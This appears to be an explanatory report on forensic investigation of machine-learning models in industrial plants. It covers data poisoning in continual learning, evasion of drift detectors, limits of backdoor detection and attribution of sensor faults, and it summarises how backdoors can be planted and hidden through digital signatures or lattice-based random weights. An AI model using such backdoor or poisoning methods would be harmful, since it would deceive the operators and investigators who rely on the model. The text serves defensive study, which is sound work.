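A third option is to run two detectors with different sequence lengths and raise an alarm if either one detects an anomaly. On artificial signals, an attacker needed 8 false samples to hide one of the larger attacks from a detector with short sequences, 5 to hide it from one with long sequences, and 62 to hide it from both together. The second detector therefore delayed the attack but did not prevent it. The delay may help a lot in a plant where engineers regularly compare gauges with independent measurements.

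### Poisoning one stage of learning

An intruder may have access to only one batch of training data, for example through a supplier. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) tests how much harm this could do. The models learned to classify photographs in stages, with new categories at each stage and no stored pictures from earlier ones. The attacker could distort the pictures in one stage, for example by blurring them, but had no access to the model or to other stages.

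In one test with ten categories, the attacker distorted half of the third stage's pictures. By the end of training, accuracy was 43.8 per cent on categories from earlier stages and 50.2 per cent on those from later stages, compared with 62.3 and 63.9 per cent without the attack. When the researchers distorted the same pictures for a model trained on all the categories at once, accuracy on the other categories did not fall. A model trained in stages is trained on the bad batch separately, without good examples of the older categories to counteract it.

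The size of the effect depended heavily on the learning method. With another method, which was much less accurate to begin with, overall accuracy never fell by more than 3.4 percentage points. The attack did much harm only when it distorted nearly every picture in the affected categories.

Routine validation may not catch this kind of poisoning. Engineers often set aside part of each new batch for testing, so if the whole batch is poisoned, the test data are too. Pawlak and colleagues found that poisoned models scored reasonably well on such data but much worse on clean pictures, which a defender in this situation would not have.

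One proposed check measures how strongly each batch changes the model's internal responses and returns to the previous checkpoint if the change is too large. With 8 per cent of batches poisoned, the check was right 92.3 per cent of the time for one type of attack and 86.2 per cent for a subtler type. These figures are misleadingly high, since a check that never raised an alarm would be right 92 per cent of the time. For the subtler attack, the check caught 60 per cent of the poisoned batches, but in 100 batches it would raise about 5 correct alarms and 11 false ones.

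Stored examples offer some protection. Pawlak and colleagues note that retraining a model on a mix of new data and clean old data is closer to training it on everything at once. But they consider it unrealistic to guarantee that the old data are clean. If someone has been falsifying a sensor's readings for months, the stored data will contain false readings too.

### How often the intruder falsifies data

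Whether later training can repair the damage depends partly on how much of the data is false. Suppose a model estimates a quantity as the mean of T batches, and an intruder raises the values in K of them by δ. The error is then

$$\frac{K\delta}{T}$$

If the intruder falsifies 10 batches and then stops, the error is 0.1δ after 100 batches and 0.01δ after 1,000. If the intruder instead falsifies every tenth batch, the error stays at 0.1δ however long the model learns.

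Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, prove more general results for models that limit how far each update can move them. Such a model chooses its new parameters by the rule

$$w_t = \arg\min_w \left\{ L_t(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|w - w_{t-1}\|^2_{H_t} \right\}$$

Here L is the loss on the newest batch. The second term penalizes moving away from the previous parameters, and the matrix H sets how strong the penalty is in each direction. A strong penalty limits the harm from a batch of false data but also slows learning from a real change.

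If an intruder falsifies only a fixed number of batches, the right defence can still bring the model to the correct answer, even if the falsifications are large. If the intruder falsifies a constant share of the batches but adds only limited noise that averages out to zero, learning is slower but can still succeed. If the falsifications are always in the same direction, as when a tank gauge is falsified by 1 mm every night, Hu and Duan prove that for some problems no method of this type can guarantee success, even when each falsification is limited in size. A penalty heavy enough to keep out the false data would also keep out genuine changes.

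For occasional attacks, Hu and Duan propose a check that compares each update with the one before it. If the result is far above its recent average, the system discards both updates. In tests on image classifiers with 10 false batches out of 100, the check found every attack. On one of the two image sets, accuracy had stayed so stable that it gave no clear sign of the attacks.

The mathematical guarantee applies under narrower conditions than the tests. It requires a linear model, falsified answers with correct inputs, and a true relation that never changes. Concept drift, the usual reason for continual learning, violates the last condition. A small, steady falsification might also never differ enough from the check's recent average to be detected, much as the tank monitor does not detect the slow drift of its gauge.

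### Attacks on drift detectors

Some systems use a separate drift detector to choose which new data people should inspect or the model should learn from. An intruder then has to fool both the detector and the model. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested this with classifiers that sort software into harmless and malicious files. The drift detectors selected the most unusual files, up to 500 in most tests, for a person to examine.

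The researchers planted a backdoor using correctly labelled harmless files that contained a trigger. With the largest alterations the researchers allowed, the poisoned classifiers labelled 87 to 100 per cent of malicious files with the trigger as harmless. But the attack succeeded overall only if the drift detector also failed to flag the malicious file, and the overall success rate sometimes fell as the researchers added more poisoned files.

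One of the drift detectors measures how far a file is from the centre of each known group in the autoencoder's compressed representation. Because the autoencoder also has to reconstruct its inputs, it must keep different poisoned files apart, and there is limited room near the centre of the harmless group. In one test, as the number of poisoned files rose from 100 to 1,000, the average distance of files with the trigger from that centre grew from 1.15 to 2.33. In a larger autoencoder the distance hardly changed, so this spreading is not a dependable defence.

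Yang and colleagues didn't use industrial data. They gave the attacker only a tenth of the original training data, which is more realistic than full knowledge, but they assumed that every file added during retraining was poisoned.

Their system retrains on the most unusual data, while the detectors in the water-treatment studies retrain only on data that raised no alarm. Either policy may let false records into the training data, the first because the records look like drift and the second if they change too slowly to raise an alarm.

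### Laboratory results and real plants

All of this evidence comes from experiments and proofs rather than investigations of real incidents, so it does not show whether anyone has poisoned a model in a working plant. Kravchik and colleagues used only recorded and artificial data, and they describe validation on a physical testbed as a natural next step.

A working plant would also be a harder target than a dataset. With sequences of 20 readings, the simpler search needed 35 false samples to hide attack 36, and the detector retrained after each one. If a plant retrained its detector weekly, an attacker would have to feed it false readings for about eight months. In that time the process might change enough to undo the poisoning, or an operator might notice something. The controller would also be acting on the false readings, so the real water level could change visibly. Kravchik and colleagues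 also found their searches too slow to run in real time.

However, they point out that state-sponsored groups often attack industrial control systems and prepare attacks for particular facilities. Such a group might be patient and well informed.

A lack of public cases would be weak evidence that poisoning doesn't happen. If poisoning works, the detector raises no alarm. Engineers who later find a gauge reading too low may clean or recalibrate it and have no reason to record an attack.

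## Telling biased data, faults and attacks apart

The record of a tank level contains a time and a number, but no reason for the number. If a fouled gauge and an intruder would each have produced the same reading at midnight, the two records are identical, and training on them produces identical models. In symbols, a training program A calculates the parameters w from the dataset D, in its order, and the random numbers r:

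$$w = A(D, r)$$

This formula has no term for intent, so a test that uses only the data and the model must give the same result for both causes. To tell them apart, investigators need either an assumption about what attacks look like or evidence from outside the dataset.

In *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024) sort AI failures into intentional ones, such as poisoning, and unintentional ones, such as design flaws and shifts in the data. Investigators start without knowing which group an error belongs to.

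Schneider and Breitinger (2023), in *Towards AI forensics*, suggest that data alone might be enough to establish malicious intent. Their example is a self-driving car's training set in which a picture of a person on a crossing is labelled "accelerate". The label is certainly wrong, but a clerk could have clicked the wrong button, or a faulty program could have shifted the labels by one row. A thousand wrong labels that all concerned one person would be much harder to explain as an accident. Even then, inferring intent requires knowing what labelling accidents usually look like, and the dataset doesn't contain that information.

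### Triggers and natural features

Suppose a foundry buys castings from a supplier that stamps a small letter in one corner of each, and nearly all of these castings are sound. An inspection model may learn to pass any casting with the letter. It could have learned the same rule if an intruder had added the letter to pictures of sound castings. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, in general, nobody can distinguish a backdoor's trigger from a naturally occurring feature without assumptions about the data or the attack.

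They support the argument with two demonstrations on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. In one, they pasted hats onto pictures of cats, which still looked fairly realistic and kept their correct labels. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to another picture. In the other, they didn't change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture made an ordinary classifier label it "tennis ball", so anyone who knew about this could use it as a ready-made backdoor.

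Every defence must therefore assume something, and Khaddaj and colleagues list what the existing ones assume and how each can fail.

| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples form a separate group in the model's internal responses | The attacker designs them to mix with the clean ones |
| The trigger has a certain size or shape | The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a hat |
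| Poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones | The attacker uses correctly labelled examples that do help |
| Many clean examples support every feature the model needs | The model needs features that are rare in the clean data |

The last assumption is especially doubtful in a plant, where the records of a rare fault may be both few and essential.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with some feature, after training on exactly k other examples that have it. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more:

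$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

To score how suspicious each picture was, researchers trained 100,000 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. They then removed the most suspicious tenth of the pictures, or a fifth in one case, and trained a new model. Across eight attacks, this raised accuracy on pictures with the attacker's trigger from between 11 and 76 per cent to between 83 and 85 per cent. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by between 1.5 and just over 3 percentage points. An earlier method did slightly better against six of the attacks but left accuracy on pictures with the trigger at 71 per cent in one of the others.

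The approach at first failed in one of the eight settings because the data contained too many poisoned examples. The models had already learned the trigger from half the data, so adding another poisoned example made no difference and the measured strength was nearly zero. The researchers corrected this by training on smaller subsets. They could measure the failure because they knew which pictures they had poisoned, which an investigator wouldn't know.

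The larger difficulty is that a clean dataset also has a strongest feature. In the foundry, this might be the supplier's letter, in which case the method would remove many legitimate pictures. The investigator would learn that the letter mattered, but not whether anyone had planted it.

This argument is most convincing for photographs, because nobody can write down how photographs in general are distributed. Engineers know much more about a plant, for instance that the liquid entering a tank must equal the liquid leaving it plus the change in the tank's contents. According to *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), earlier work found that realistic attacks on industrial systems have to satisfy such physical constraints, which rules out many of the alterations possible with pictures. But readings from a fouled gauge violate the balance in the same way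 as falsified readings. Physical laws therefore help investigators find an incorrect reading, but not who or what made it incorrect.

### How much data a general detector would need

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, put a number on the difficulty. They consider a detector that has the training data and knows exactly how clean data are distributed, but knows nothing about the attacker. For the detector to be wrong with probability at most α whatever the clean data and the attack, the number of training records N must satisfy

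$$N \ge \frac{\ln 2\alpha}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2\alpha)^2}{4} + (\beta|\mathcal{X}| - 1)\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

Here |X| is the number of different possible records, and β is the largest permitted overlap between clean and poisoned data, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

Twelve sensors that can each show 100 values can produce 10^24 different records. With an overlap of up to one half and an error probability of 5 per cent, the detector needs at least a trillion training records. A plant that collects one record a minute would need about two million years to collect them. If the number of possible records is infinite, the detector can do no better than a coin toss in the worst case, however much data it has.

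The result concerns detectors that must work against every possible attack on every possible kind of data. Real plant data fill only a tiny part of the 10^24 combinations, and an investigator may have good reason to look for one particular kind of falsification. Pichler and colleagues state that detection can work in specific scenarios. They also criticise almost all studies of defences for testing them only on models with backdoors, which doesn't show how often a defence would wrongly flag a clean model. This false alarm rate may matter more to an investigator than the detection rate, since a false alarm could end the search for an ordinary fault.

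### Backdoors that cryptography hides

Those limits come from a lack of information. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who has the complete model and all its training data, because finding it would take too much computation.

Their first construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The malicious trainer adds a hidden check that treats part of every input as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever output the trainer wants. Testing won't reveal this, because nobody without the key can feasibly find an input on which the altered model and the original differ. Someone who examined the model's parameters might still notice the added check.

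The second construction withstands even that examination. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, which classifies an input x by the sign of a weighted sum:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\bigl(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\bigr)\right)$$

An honest trainer draws the numbers g at random and then learns the weights w from the data. A malicious trainer draws g so that adding a secret key to the input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of each cosine and so changes the decision. Without the key, telling these numbers from an honest trainer's is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that newer encryption depends on.

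In this construction, the trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and the correct data, and tampers only with the random numbers. Exact replay, which seemed the best way to recover a past model, would not expose the backdoor, because repeating the training with the recorded random numbers would produce the same model with the same backdoor. A plant could block this attack by supplying the random numbers itself, but it would still have to verify that the trainer used them.

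The proof has limits that matter for a plant:

- It concerns a malicious trainer, such as a dishonest supplier, whereas many intruders could only alter data. Goldwasser and colleagues think that poisoning data would probably leave detectable traces.
- It rests on the widely believed but unproven assumption that the lattice problems are hard.
- The version that withstands full inspection covers only networks with one hidden layer. As *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out, their weights also come from a known random distribution, which is unlike most trained models.

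In a continually learning system, later updates might destroy a backdoor. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can rebuild any network so that further training by gradient descent does not change it. Engineers at a plant that relied on updates would probably notice that the updates had no effect, though. In 2022, it was still unknown whether the better-hidden backdoors could survive further training.

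### Later replies to the cryptographic result

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to deep networks and makes the hiding stronger. The models with and without the backdoor are so similar statistically that even someone with unlimited computing power could tell them apart only slightly better than by guessing. The proof requires a first layer of random numbers that training never changes, later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and whole-number inputs. The backdoor also has a different effect, making two very different inputs produce almost the same output. The paper criticizes the 2022 work because one of its fully hidden backdoors gives the key's owner less power than anyone could get without the key, so a hidden backdoor is not necessarily useful.

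Attacks through training data are, in theory, easier to investigate. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors in which the secret rule for recognising a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If the model could learn the rule from those examples, a defender who has the model and an equal number of correctly sorted inputs with and without the trigger can learn it too, by repeating the attacker's training. Experiments on four language models supported this, as every backdoor that worked for the attacker could also be reconstructed.

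An investigator who has only one wrongly passed casting doesn't have those examples. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing a rule from detecting that a backdoor exists. This distinction matters for the foundry model because an investigator could reconstruct the rule "pass castings with the letter" perfectly and still not know whether it came from an intruder or from a good supplier.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies attacks that must work for a randomly chosen trigger. If computing power is unlimited, defending against them is exactly as hard as learning the function. With realistic limits on computing power, defence is easier than learning, but it is impossible for models complex enough that their workings can be hidden.

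Another reply gives up on detection and tries to repair the output. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody has seen. Their methods need an assumption about the true relation between inputs and outputs, for example that it is nearly linear. In simplified form, if f is linear and has no constant term, then for any u

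$$f(x) = f(x+u) - f(u)$$

Suppose the correct output is 2a + b, but a backdoor makes the model answer 20 instead of 9 for the input (3, 3). A tester picks a random u, say (1, 4), and adds it to the input to get (4, 7). The model gives 15 for (4, 7) and 6 for u, and the difference is the correct answer, 9. Repeating this with other random values and taking the median guards against an occasional wrong answer.

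This procedure could suit a simple soft sensor, but it helps operators more than investigators because it would correct an isolated error in the model the same way whether an attacker or a flawed batch of data had caused it. It would not help with the tank, where the reading itself is wrong.

### Drift that somebody stages

Some researchers try to separate attacks from ordinary change as the data arrive. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, write that existing drift detectors cannot tell the two apart, because they measure how much the data have changed and ignore what the new records contain. An attacker can exploit this by injecting single corrupted records, which slow the model's adaptation to a real change, or a group of false records that agree with each other. Such a group can cause a false drift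 alarm or lead the model to adapt to a change that never happened, and methods that look for isolated odd records won't find it.

Their own detector is a neural network that learns to reconstruct recent records. It averages the reconstruction error R over each batch of data and fits a straight line to the averages. If t is the batch number and n the number of batches, the slope is

$$Q = \frac{n\sum tR_t - \sum t \sum R_t}{n\sum t^2 - \left(\sum t\right)^2}$$

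Errors of 0.10, 0.10, 0.13 and 0.16 in four successive batches give a slope of 0.021 a batch, which suggests the process is moving away from what the network has learned. The researchers also limit the influence of unusual records on training to keep a few poisoned records from distorting the network.

The detector was reportedly highly robust on benchmark streams with injected attacks, whether all or only some of the true answers were available. This result depends on the stated assumption that real drift becomes more and more common as the stream continues, while attacks come and go and make up a small share of the records. If an intruder lowers a tank reading by 1 mm every night, all the new readings are false and the change never goes away, so by this criterion the attack counts as real drift. A brief but genuine disturbance, such as a blocked pipe that workers clear within the hour,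 could look like an attack.

A drift alarm is also weak evidence of which records are poisoned. *Online AutoML* (2026) compared alarms with the poisoned records in data from networks of internet-connected devices. No alarm coincided with a poisoned record when the attacker changed labels, and a few did when the attacker added noise. In one test at a poisoning rate of 0.4, only one of 24 alarms coincided with a poisoned record. An investigator who examined only the records at the alarms would have missed nearly all the poison. The absence of an alarm is no better as evidence, since *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that common detectors can miss drift that follows certain patterns.

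### Attacks that look like ordinary bias

An intruder who understands how plants collect data can choose an attack that has an innocent explanation, as in the hat pictures example. Suppose a plant's inspectors reject scratches longer than 5 mm, and an intruder wants the model to pass scratches up to 7 mm. The intruder could change the labels of some 6 mm scratches from "reject" to "pass". These changes would look like the work of a lenient inspector. If they were all recorded under one real inspector's name, managers might retrain that person and stop investigating.

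Deleting data can be even harder to notice because every remaining record is true. If somebody removes the records of low-power operation, the model will perform badly at low power, just as it would if the plant had rarely run that way. An attacker who controls only the order of the records can also change the model, as the earlier example with the values 10 and 20 shows. Network delays can reorder records too.

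Such attacks must still match the other evidence that an innocent explanation would produce. A lenient inspector would probably be lenient on every production line, and on paper forms as well as in the database. If a plant rarely ran at low power, its fuel bills and production reports would reflect that. An intruder who has altered one database may not be able to alter all these records, so investigators should ask what else would be true if the innocent explanation were right.

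Harmless changes can also look like attacks. Some industrial detectors raise an alarm when messages arrive at irregular intervals. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* describes how researchers at RWTH Aachen University simulated the same process with wired and wireless links. On the wired links, messages arrived about every 46 or 100 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of less than half a millisecond. With wireless interference, the average hardly changed, but the standard deviation rose to over 1.4 milliseconds on several links. This is enough to set off alarms in timing-based products, which cannot distinguish a noisy radio link from an intrusion. A plant that installs wireless equipment could therefore get both biased data from lost messages and false signs of an attack.

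### Weighing attacks against technical failures

No single observation shows whether biased data, a fault or an attack caused an error, so some engineers combine several observations in a Bayesian network. This is a diagram that links possible causes to their effects and assigns a probability to each link. When someone enters an observation, a program recalculates the probability of every cause.

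A 2021 case study by Sabarathinam Chockalingam and colleagues applies this to floodgates, the movable barriers that hold back high water. Their model is meant for operators who have found that a water-level sensor is giving incorrect measurements. It includes factors that make an attack or a failure more likely, and observations or test results that each cause would tend to produce. An operator who misjudges the cause could replace a working sensor while an attacker keeps falsifying the readings, or disconnect the network and still have a broken sensor.

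Experts in safety and security supplied both the structure of the network and its probabilities. That is reasonable when few attacks have been recorded, but it means the results are calculated from expert judgement. The validation covered only which causes and observations belong in the network and how they are connected, not the probabilities. The study therefore gives no figure for how often the network would identify the right cause in real incidents.

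### The tank calculation

The overfilled tank shows what such a calculation can do. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a cause C after evidence E:

$$P(C \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid C)\,P(C)}{\sum_{k} P(E \mid C_k)\,P(C_k)}$$

The prior, P(C), is the probability of the cause before the evidence, and the sum covers all the causes under consideration. Suppose engineers give fouling a prior of 0.90, a change in the process 0.08 and falsification 0.02. The numbers in this example are invented.

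The first piece of evidence is the record of 200 falling readings. P(E | C) is the same for all three causes, so it cancels out. The probabilities remain 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, so engineers learn nothing about the cause from these readings, however long they study them.

The engineers then install a clean pressure gauge, calibrated for the original liquid, next to the old one. If the liquid had become lighter, the new gauge would also read too low. It reads the correct level, so they can rule out a process change. The probability of fouling rises to 0.90/0.92, or 97.8 per cent, and that of falsification to 2.2 per cent.

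Next, they discover that somebody wrote a new setting to the gauge's configuration shortly before day 1, and nobody can explain it. They judge that an unexplained write of this kind has a probability of 0.01 if the gauge is fouled and 0.50 if someone is falsifying its readings. The probability of falsification is now

$$\frac{0.50 \times 0.02}{0.50 \times 0.02 + 0.01 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.010}{0.019} \approx 0.53$$

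One observation from outside the training data has raised the probability of falsification from about 2 per cent to 53 per cent, but this result depends heavily on the prior. In the table, the prior probability of a process change is fixed at 8 per cent, and fouling has the remainder.

| Falsification beforehand | Falsification after both pieces of evidence |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 10% |
| 1% | 35% |
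| 2% | 53% |
| 5% | 74% |
| 10% | 86% |

A plant can hardly use its own history to choose between these rows. Suppose it has investigated 50 drifting gauges and never found an attack. If attacks caused 5.8 per cent of such drifts, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of finding none in 50. The true share could therefore plausibly be anywhere from zero to nearly 6 per cent, which puts the final probability anywhere from zero to about 77 per cent. Engineers may also have recorded some past falsifications as fouling.

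The other probabilities matter just as much. An unexplained write is much stronger evidence of falsification in a plant that documents its work well. If technicians often forget to document their work, such a write might have a probability of 0.05 even when the gauge is only fouled, and the probability of falsification is then 18 per cent instead of 53. In a plant that documents everything, the write might have a probability of 0.001 when the gauge is fouled, and the probability of falsification would be 92 per cent.

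Further evidence can bring the probability of falsification back down. Suppose engineers open the old gauge and find deposits. The probability of finding them is 0.95 if fouling caused the drift and 0.30 if it did not, since many working gauges are a little dirty. The probability of falsification then falls from 53 to 26 per cent.

Engineers can also easily count the same evidence twice. If they find a second unexplained write and treat it as independent of the first, the estimated probability of falsification rises from 53 to 98 per cent. But if both writes came from one session, an undocumented maintenance visit could explain the two about as well as it explained one, so the second write should hardly change the estimate.

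The calculation can also be wrong because it leaves out a cause. For example, a technician may have set up an automatic correction in good faith that mistakenly lowers the reading by 1 mm a day. If the engineers give this mistake a prior of 0.03, subtracted from the prior for fouling, and an unexplained write is as likely under it as under falsification, the probabilities become 45 per cent for the technician's mistake, 30 per cent for falsification and 26 per cent for fouling. An intruder is then no longer the most likely explanation, although the evidence is the same.

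### Two disputed incidents at water plants

In November 2011 a pump burned out at the Curran-Gardner water district near Springfield, Illinois. The control system's records showed a login from a Russian IP address. A state intelligence centre reported that an intruder had stolen login details from a software supplier and damaged the pump by switching the system on and off. The report leaked, and news outlets described the incident as possibly the first destructive foreign cyberattack on an American utility.

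The Department of Homeland Security and the FBI investigated and found no evidence of an intrusion. *Wired* reported that month that the login belonged to a contractor who had helped set up the control system. The utility had asked him to look at some data in June, five months before the pump failed, while he was on holiday in Russia. Nobody had called him before the state centre issued its report.

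The login record was genuine, and a login from Russia was unusual for a small water district in Illinois. But the analysis left out the possibility that an authorised person had logged in while travelling, much as the engineers in the tank example first left out the technician. The five-month gap should also have made a connection with the pump seem less likely.

The case of Oldsmar, Florida, is less settled. The county sheriff said that on 5 February 2021 someone took control of an operator's screen at the city's water plant and raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical used to control acidity, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. The operator saw the change and reversed it at once. In a joint advisory, CISA, the FBI and other agencies described the incident as unauthorised access, probably through desktop-sharing software.

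In 2023 the former city manager said publicly that there had been no attack and that the employee credited with stopping one had probably caused the incident by accident. The FBI then said it had not been able to confirm that a targeted intrusion had started the incident. This does not prove that the employee made a mistake, since an intrusion could have left too little evidence to confirm. Investigators cannot tell from the changed setting alone who changed it, because desktop-sharing software gives a remote user the same screen and controls as the operator on site.

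## Keeping and recovering the evidence

Disputes like the one over Oldsmar are hard to settle when nobody kept the relevant records. A plant can keep most of what an investigator would need, and for small models this costs very little. If it hasn't, specialists can sometimes rebuild a model from the memory of the computer that ran it, as long as the computer has stayed on.

### The records behind one decision

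Suppose a soft sensor gives a wrong concentration estimate at 14:00, and an operator trusts it and opens a valve too far. An investigator needs ten kinds of record to reconstruct this decision, and each missing kind leaves a different question unanswered.

| Record | Question that stays open without it |
|---|---|
| Raw input | Did the sensor send a bad value, or did later processing spoil a good one? |
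| Preprocessing steps and settings | What numbers did the model actually receive? |
| Model version | Would the model in use at 14:00 have given this estimate, and which inputs did it rely on? |
| Training batches and their order | Which data had changed the model before the error? |
| Random seeds | Did chance in training contribute to the error? |
| Software and hardware versions | If a replay gives a different answer, is the model different or only the arithmetic? |
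| Stored memory, such as notes, past examples and running averages | What did the system use besides its parameters? |
| Output | Did the model err, or did other software alter its answer? |
| Operator action | Did the harm follow from the estimate or from the response to it? |
| Access records | Who could have changed any of these things? |

A plant should keep raw inputs as well as processed ones, because averaging can hide a bad reading. If a sensor reports 50 every minute for half an hour, except for one reading of 500, the half-hour average is 65. That looks like a moderate rise in the process, but the raw readings show a single bad value.

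Investigators also need to be able to match the records with one another, so each stored output needs the identifier of the model version that produced it, and the systems' clocks have to be synchronized. If the clock on the model's server runs ten minutes fast, the server will stamp a 14:00 estimate as 14:10, and an operator who reacted to the estimate at 14:05 will seem to have acted before it was made.

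Sensor readings take up little space. At 16 bytes for each reading and its timestamp, 29 sensors reporting every minute produce about 244 megabytes a year. But a camera that takes one 5-megabyte picture a second produces about 158 terabytes a year, so an inspection system may have to discard most of its pictures. If it keeps the pictures of rejected parts and a random sample of the rest, investigators can still estimate how often it passed bad parts.

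### The cost of checkpoints

A checkpoint's size is its number of parameters times the space each one takes, here 4 bytes. Of the four models in the table, the middle two are neural networks that *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) recovered from computer memory. A later study, *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues), recovered the largest, the language model Llama 3.

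| Model | Parameters | One copy | Two copies a day for a year | Hourly copies for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line soft sensor with 12 inputs | 13 | 52 bytes | 38 kilobytes | 456 kilobytes |
| Small recurrent network | 920,385 | 3.7 megabytes | 2.7 gigabytes | 32 gigabytes |
| Image classifier | 94.6 million | 378 megabytes | 276 gigabytes | 3.3 terabytes |
| Llama 3 | 8.0 billion | 32 gigabytes | 23 terabytes | 280 terabytes |

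A plant that updates a simple soft sensor after every laboratory result could keep a year of versions in less space than one photograph, so storage cost is no reason to discard them. For a large language model, storage cost may be a reason to discard old versions. Resuming training exactly where it stopped takes even more space, because the widely used Adam algorithm keeps two additional numbers for each parameter, which triples the size of the checkpoint.

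Storing only the parameters that an update changes can save space if the update changes few of them. Suppose an update changes 1 per cent of the small recurrent network's parameters. A list of these needs about 4 bytes for each position and 4 for each new value, which comes to 74 kilobytes, compared with 3.7 megabytes for a full copy. If more than half of the parameters change, the list is larger than a full copy. Ordinary training changes nearly all of them, so this method mainly suits systems that freeze most of the model.

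An engineer can also make an update compact by restricting the change in a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters to the product of two thin tables, one 8 columns wide and the other 8 rows high. Together, the thin tables contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full table.

Differences are also more fragile than full copies. To rebuild version 500, an investigator may need the first version and all 499 differences, and one damaged file makes every later version unrecoverable. A full copy after every 50 updates limits the loss. Storing new values is also safer than storing differences, because rounding a difference can lose part of the new value. With three significant digits, the change from 100 to 0.123 rounds to −99.9, and adding that to 100 gives 0.1 instead of 0.123.

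A plant can also keep occasional checkpoints and recalculate the versions in between from the stored training data. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, give the storage needed as

$$\frac{E\,S}{k}\,|W|$$

Here E is the number of passes through the data, S the number of training steps in each pass, k the number of steps between checkpoints and |W| the size of one checkpoint. If each hourly update of the small network takes 1,000 steps, saving a checkpoint at every step would take up 32 terabytes a year, and saving one every thousand steps would take up 32 gigabytes. This reduction in storage depends on being able to repeat the steps between checkpoints exactly, or nearly so.

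### Provenance, hashes and tamper-evident logs

A provenance record, unlike a folder of checkpoints, shows how one version of a system became the next. For each update, it should list the earlier version, the data and their order, the training program and its settings, the resulting version, the time, and the person or rule that started the update.

Cryptographic hashes make these identifiers reliable. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, 32 bytes long for the common function SHA-256. Changing one digit of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same code. If a checkpoint's hash matches the one recorded in March, it is the same file that existed in March.

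Separate hashes don't protect a log from someone who can replace both a record and its hash. A tamper-evident log links the records together. If r is the nth record and H the hash function, the log stores

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, r_n)$$

Each hash depends on the one before, so changing record 120 makes every later hash wrong. An intruder with full control of the log could recalculate them all, or delete the last few records. The plant must therefore regularly send the latest hash to a place the intruder cannot alter, such as another company's server. If the plant sends it every midnight, an intruder who gains control at noon can rewrite that morning's records without detection, but any change to the previous days' records would be detectable.

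A hash can show that a record has not changed since it was hashed, but not that the sensor reading was true. In the tank example, all 200 false readings would pass the check whether the gauge was fouled or an intruder had falsified them inside the gauge before hashing. If the check failed, investigators would know that the stored readings had changed after hashing, but either a person or a faulty disk could have changed them.

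Hashes calculated at the controller can reveal changes to readings on their way to the historian, which hashes calculated only at the historian would miss. A plant that does both can compare them. If the controller's hash matches its own stored reading but the historian holds a different value, the change happened between the two. Hashes at either point miss readings that never entered the log, so the records also need consecutive numbers to make gaps visible.

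### Proof-of-learning

Hashes identify a model and its supposed training data, but they don't prove that the data produced the model. Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning for this purpose, mainly so that companies could prove they had trained a model that someone else claimed. During training, the owner saves periodic checkpoints, the index numbers of the examples used at each step, hashes of those examples, and the settings. The owner then signs the whole record and can have it timestamped.

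To check the record, a verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the next k steps with the listed data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Different hardware rounds differently, so the verifier accepts any result within a set distance of that checkpoint. Checking every step would take as much computation as training, so the verifier checks only the largest changes in each pass through the data, where shortcuts should be easiest to notice. The owner can keep the data private until a dispute arises, because the hashes prevent the owner from substituting other data later. This would suit a supplier with confidential data.

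Jia and colleagues also considered models that start from earlier models, as every version in a continually learning system does. The verifier then needs a valid proof for the earlier model, and for the one before that. The chance of accepting the whole chain is the product of the chances for its links. If an honest update passes with a probability of 99.9 per cent, a chain of 730 honest updates passes with a probability of

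$$0.999^{730} \approx 0.48$$

It is better to check each update when it happens, while someone can still investigate a failed check, than to check a year's chain of updates after an accident.

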